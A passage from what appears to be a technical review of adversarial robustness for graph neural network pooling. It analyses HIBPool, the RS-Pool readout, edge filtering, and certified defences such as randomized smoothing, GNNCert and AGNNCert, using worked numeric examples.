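HIBPool lost far less accuracy than DiffPool and ASAP, but the comparison favours it. HIBPool forms its groups with Louvain, which uses only the edges, so feature noise cannot change them, whereas it can change the groups in DiffPool and ASAP. DiffPool's result on NCI1 is also odd, because the two classes are about equal in size and a network disrupted by random noise should still be right about half the time.

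On PROTEINS, HIBPool scored 81.08% in every run at each of the three highest noise levels. That is 90 correct out of 111 graphs, a tenth of the data set. The identical scores suggest that the predictions no longer depended on the features. HIBPool could still use the intact edges, partly because it weights node vectors by structural measures such as neighbour counts. If the predictions did not depend on the features, the test shows that HIBPool can do without them, but not that it can resist an attack on features it needs.

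Roy and colleagues did not run the noise test on a version without the penalty, so the fixed groups may account for much of the stability. They also did not test edge edits, which can change Louvain's groups directly. In the four-node example, modularity resists one injected edge. With b–c added to the genuine edges a–b and c–d, the correct pairs have Q = 1/6, while merging b with c and leaving a and d alone gives −1/6. Adding a–d as well defeats modularity and any other rule based on structure alone.

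### A steadier readout

Ennadir and colleagues designed RS-Pool to replace the final readout. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the node vectors after the last convolution. RS-Pool finds the unit vector v that maximises the length of Hv, which is the direction in which the node vectors extend furthest overall. It outputs τv, where τ is a scaling factor.

The method finds v by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by HᵀH and rescaling the result to length 1. Two rounds were enough with graph convolutions, while the experiments with graph isomorphism layers used five. Training on PROTEINS took 149 seconds, compared with 57 for the sum readout.

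#### Why the gap matters

The length of Hv for the best direction is the largest singular value, σ₁. The second largest, σ₂, is the greatest length that any direction at right angles to v can give. For feature attacks, Ennadir and colleagues bound the movement of the output by

γ = √2 τ ε K Σᵤ ŵᵤ² / (σ₁ − σ₂)

where ε, K and the walk counts ŵᵤ have the same meanings as in the bounds for ordinary readouts. A wide gap between σ₁ and σ₂ keeps the bound small. Whatever the gap, the output cannot move by more than 2τ, because v always has length 1.

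The gap plays much the same role as the selection margin. Suppose a graph has two unconnected nodes with vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1.8). The singular values are 2 and 1.8, so the gap is 0.2, and v is (1, 0). If an attacker shortens the first vector to 1.89 and lengthens the second to 1.91, each length changes by just over half the gap, and v turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1). With τ = 1, RS-Pool's output moves by 1.41, while the mean readout moves by 0.08.

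This example also shows an error in the proof, which bounds the sine of the angle by the size of the change divided by the clean gap. That bound is 0.55 here, but the true sine is 1. The jump still falls within the final bound for a one-layer network with weights of 1, because that bound uses the sum of the squared walk counts where the square root of that sum would be enough.

#### Results and tuning

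Under the gradient attack on edges, RS-Pool had the highest accuracy of the eight pooling methods on all eight data sets. Its largest lead was on D&D, where it scored 30.4% and the next best method, SortPool, scored 16.6%. However, always choosing the larger class on D&D would score 59%. On REDDIT-B, RS-Pool scored 74.0% and the sum readout 69.0%. On the other six data sets, its lead was between 0.4 and 3.4 points.

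RS-Pool also had the highest accuracy under attack on all six data sets tested with graph isomorphism layers, though it was sometimes less accurate than alternatives on clean graphs. On ER_MD, its accuracy under attack was 60.1%, compared with 40.8% for SortPool, but its clean accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 72.7% for the mean readout.

Ennadir and colleagues tuned τ for each data set to balance clean accuracy against robustness, an advantage the sum, mean and maximum readouts did not have. The bound treats τ as fixed, but in these experiments τ was σ₁ divided by a constant, so an attack could change the length of the output as well as its direction.

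RS-Pool is differentiable, so a gradient attack can take it into account. But an attacker who understood the method would probably try to narrow the gap between σ₁ and σ₂, which this attack was not designed to do.

#### After a pooling layer has chosen wrongly

A readout cannot restore a node that an earlier layer has dropped. Suppose the three nodes that should remain have vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Their singular values are 2 and 1.41, and the leading right singular vector v is (0, 1). If an attack makes the pooling layer keep a node with vector (1, 0) instead of the third node, the singular values become 1.73 and 0, and v becomes (1, 0). The gap between the singular values grows from 0.59 to 1.73, so a wide gap does not show that the pooling layer chose the right nodes.

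RS-Pool may still help with smaller errors. If most of the kept nodes have similar vectors, one wrong node will barely change the direction of v. Wrongly merged supernodes cause the same difficulty as wrongly kept nodes, because RS-Pool receives only their blended vectors. These limits follow from the method. Ennadir and colleagues' experiments, which probably pooled only once, do not show how RS-Pool performs after stacked pooling layers.

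### Filtering edges before merging

Another defence deletes suspicious edges before the network processes the graph. Ennadir and colleagues describe an earlier filter that deletes edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has.

The filter has to run before coarsening, which can hide an injected edge inside a supernode, as GNNGuard's loss of accuracy on coarsened Pubmed suggests. Even a filter placed just before the first pooling layer may be too late, because a convolution may already have smoothed the features. In the path a–b–c–d, with features 1, 1, 0 and 0, the injected edge b–c stands out because its endpoints differ by 1. After a layer that averages each node with its neighbours, the values are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The endpoints of every edge now differ by 1/3, so the filter cannot distinguish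 the injected edge from the others. It should therefore run on the original features, before any convolution.

Filtering early is still unreliable. In the six-node example, the harmful edge 3–6 joins nodes whose features differ by 0.3, while the difference is 0.9 for the genuine edge 3–4 and 0.6 for the genuine edge 4–5. Any threshold strict enough to remove the attacker's edge also removes those two. An attacker who knows the threshold can choose edges that pass. The filter also can't restore an edge the attacker has deleted.

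Such filters are poorly suited to molecules. If the features record only the element, a carbon atom and an oxygen atom have a Jaccard similarity of zero, although bonds between them are common. Ennadir and colleagues also warn that removing nodes does more harm in graph classification, where graphs are often small and the defender does not know whether a graph has been attacked.

### Certificates

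A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a model's label for a particular graph. Certified accuracy is the share of test graphs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate at that budget. This figure holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

The defences above offer no such proof for the predicted label. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022) showing that more advanced attacks can break defences that have only experimental support.

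#### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) uses randomized smoothing to certify any graph neural network against edge edits. Suppose the noise switches each pair of nodes between connected and unconnected with probability 0.1. If the attacker edits one edge, the probability of producing any particular noisy graph changes by a factor of at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. If 95% of the noisy copies of the clean graph get the correct label, the edit can raise the other labels' combined share from 5% to at most 45%, so the correct label keeps its majority. With two edits the factor can reach 81, and the bound no longer guarantees the correct label.

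The argument does not depend on how the network computes its labels. A pooling layer may select different nodes on different copies, but the same limit still applies to the vote shares. In practice one estimates these shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

Noise of this strength badly damages small graphs. A molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds has 403 pairs of atoms without a bond, so the noise adds about 40 false bonds and removes about 3 real ones. The pooling layers then rank or group atoms in a graph where most of the bonds are false.

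#### Voting over subgraphs

GNNCert divides the edges among several subgraphs instead of using random noise. A hash function, which turns text into a seemingly arbitrary number, assigns each edge to a subgraph based on the identifiers of its endpoints. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and features but only its share of the edges. The network classifies each subgraph, and the majority label becomes the final prediction.

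An added or deleted edge affects only one subgraph, so it can change only one vote. If 23 of 31 subgraphs vote "harmless" and 8 vote "malicious", seven edits can at worst make the result 16 to 15, and the label stays "harmless". The guarantee holds with certainty for any base classifier, because an unchanged subgraph gives an unchanged prediction. For feature edits, Xia and colleagues instead divide the features among the subgraphs and keep all the edges in each. GNNCert outperformed three earlier certificates in their experiments on eight data sets, but their default base classifier was a graph isomorphism network, not a hierarchical one.

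*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) extends the method to injected and deleted nodes. One version divides the edges among subgraphs, as GNNCert does. If an injected node has three edges, they fall into at most three subgraphs, and the node is isolated in the others. The proof relies on message passing, in which an isolated node cannot change another node's vector.

That reasoning fails for selection pooling, because an isolated node can still take another node's place in the ranking or increase the number of nodes the layer keeps. One injected node could then change every vote. Deleting isolated nodes from each subgraph before classification would restore the guarantee, because any subgraph without the injected node's edges would then be the same as before the attack.

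The other version divides the nodes into groups. For graph classification, it keeps only one group in each subgraph and links every node in that group to an extra node with a feature of zero. An injected node appears in only one subgraph, however many edges it has, so it can change only one vote. By the same reasoning as for GNNCert, this guarantee should also cover networks with pooling layers.

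Li and Wang report that both versions reach about 60% certified accuracy on graph classification at a perturbation size of 10. In the version that divides edges, this size includes every edge of an injected, deleted or altered node. In the other version, each such node counts once.

#### What the guarantee costs

To withstand ten edge edits, the vote needs at least 21 subgraphs, even if they all agree. An average NCI1 compound has about 32 bonds, so each subgraph would have one or two. Selection pooling would rank almost isolated atoms, and cluster pooling would have hardly any groups to find. Xia and colleagues improved their guarantees by also training the base classifier on subgraphs, but a network trained this way learns little about the larger structures that hierarchical pooling is meant to capture. The certificate is more practical for large graphs, where each subgraph can keep some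 structure.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the idea to changes in the training data. Its certificates cover up to 25 arbitrary changes on node-classification data sets and up to 30 on graph-classification ones. On Cora-ML, a citation network, the defence lowered a graph convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 73% to 68%. This loss of accuracy was measured for node classification, not for a network with pooling layers.

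#### Node identifiers

The voting certificates also assume that the attacker cannot change the identifiers of existing nodes. GNNCert uses these identifiers to divide the graph, so renumbering the nodes can change every subgraph and every vote, even though the graph is the same. Account numbers in a social network may be stable enough. But if a malware detector numbers blocks of code by their position in the program, inserting one block near the start would renumber all the later ones, and the certificate would no longer apply. Randomized smoothing does not have this weakness if it applies the same noise to every pair of nodes and the base network ignores node numbering.
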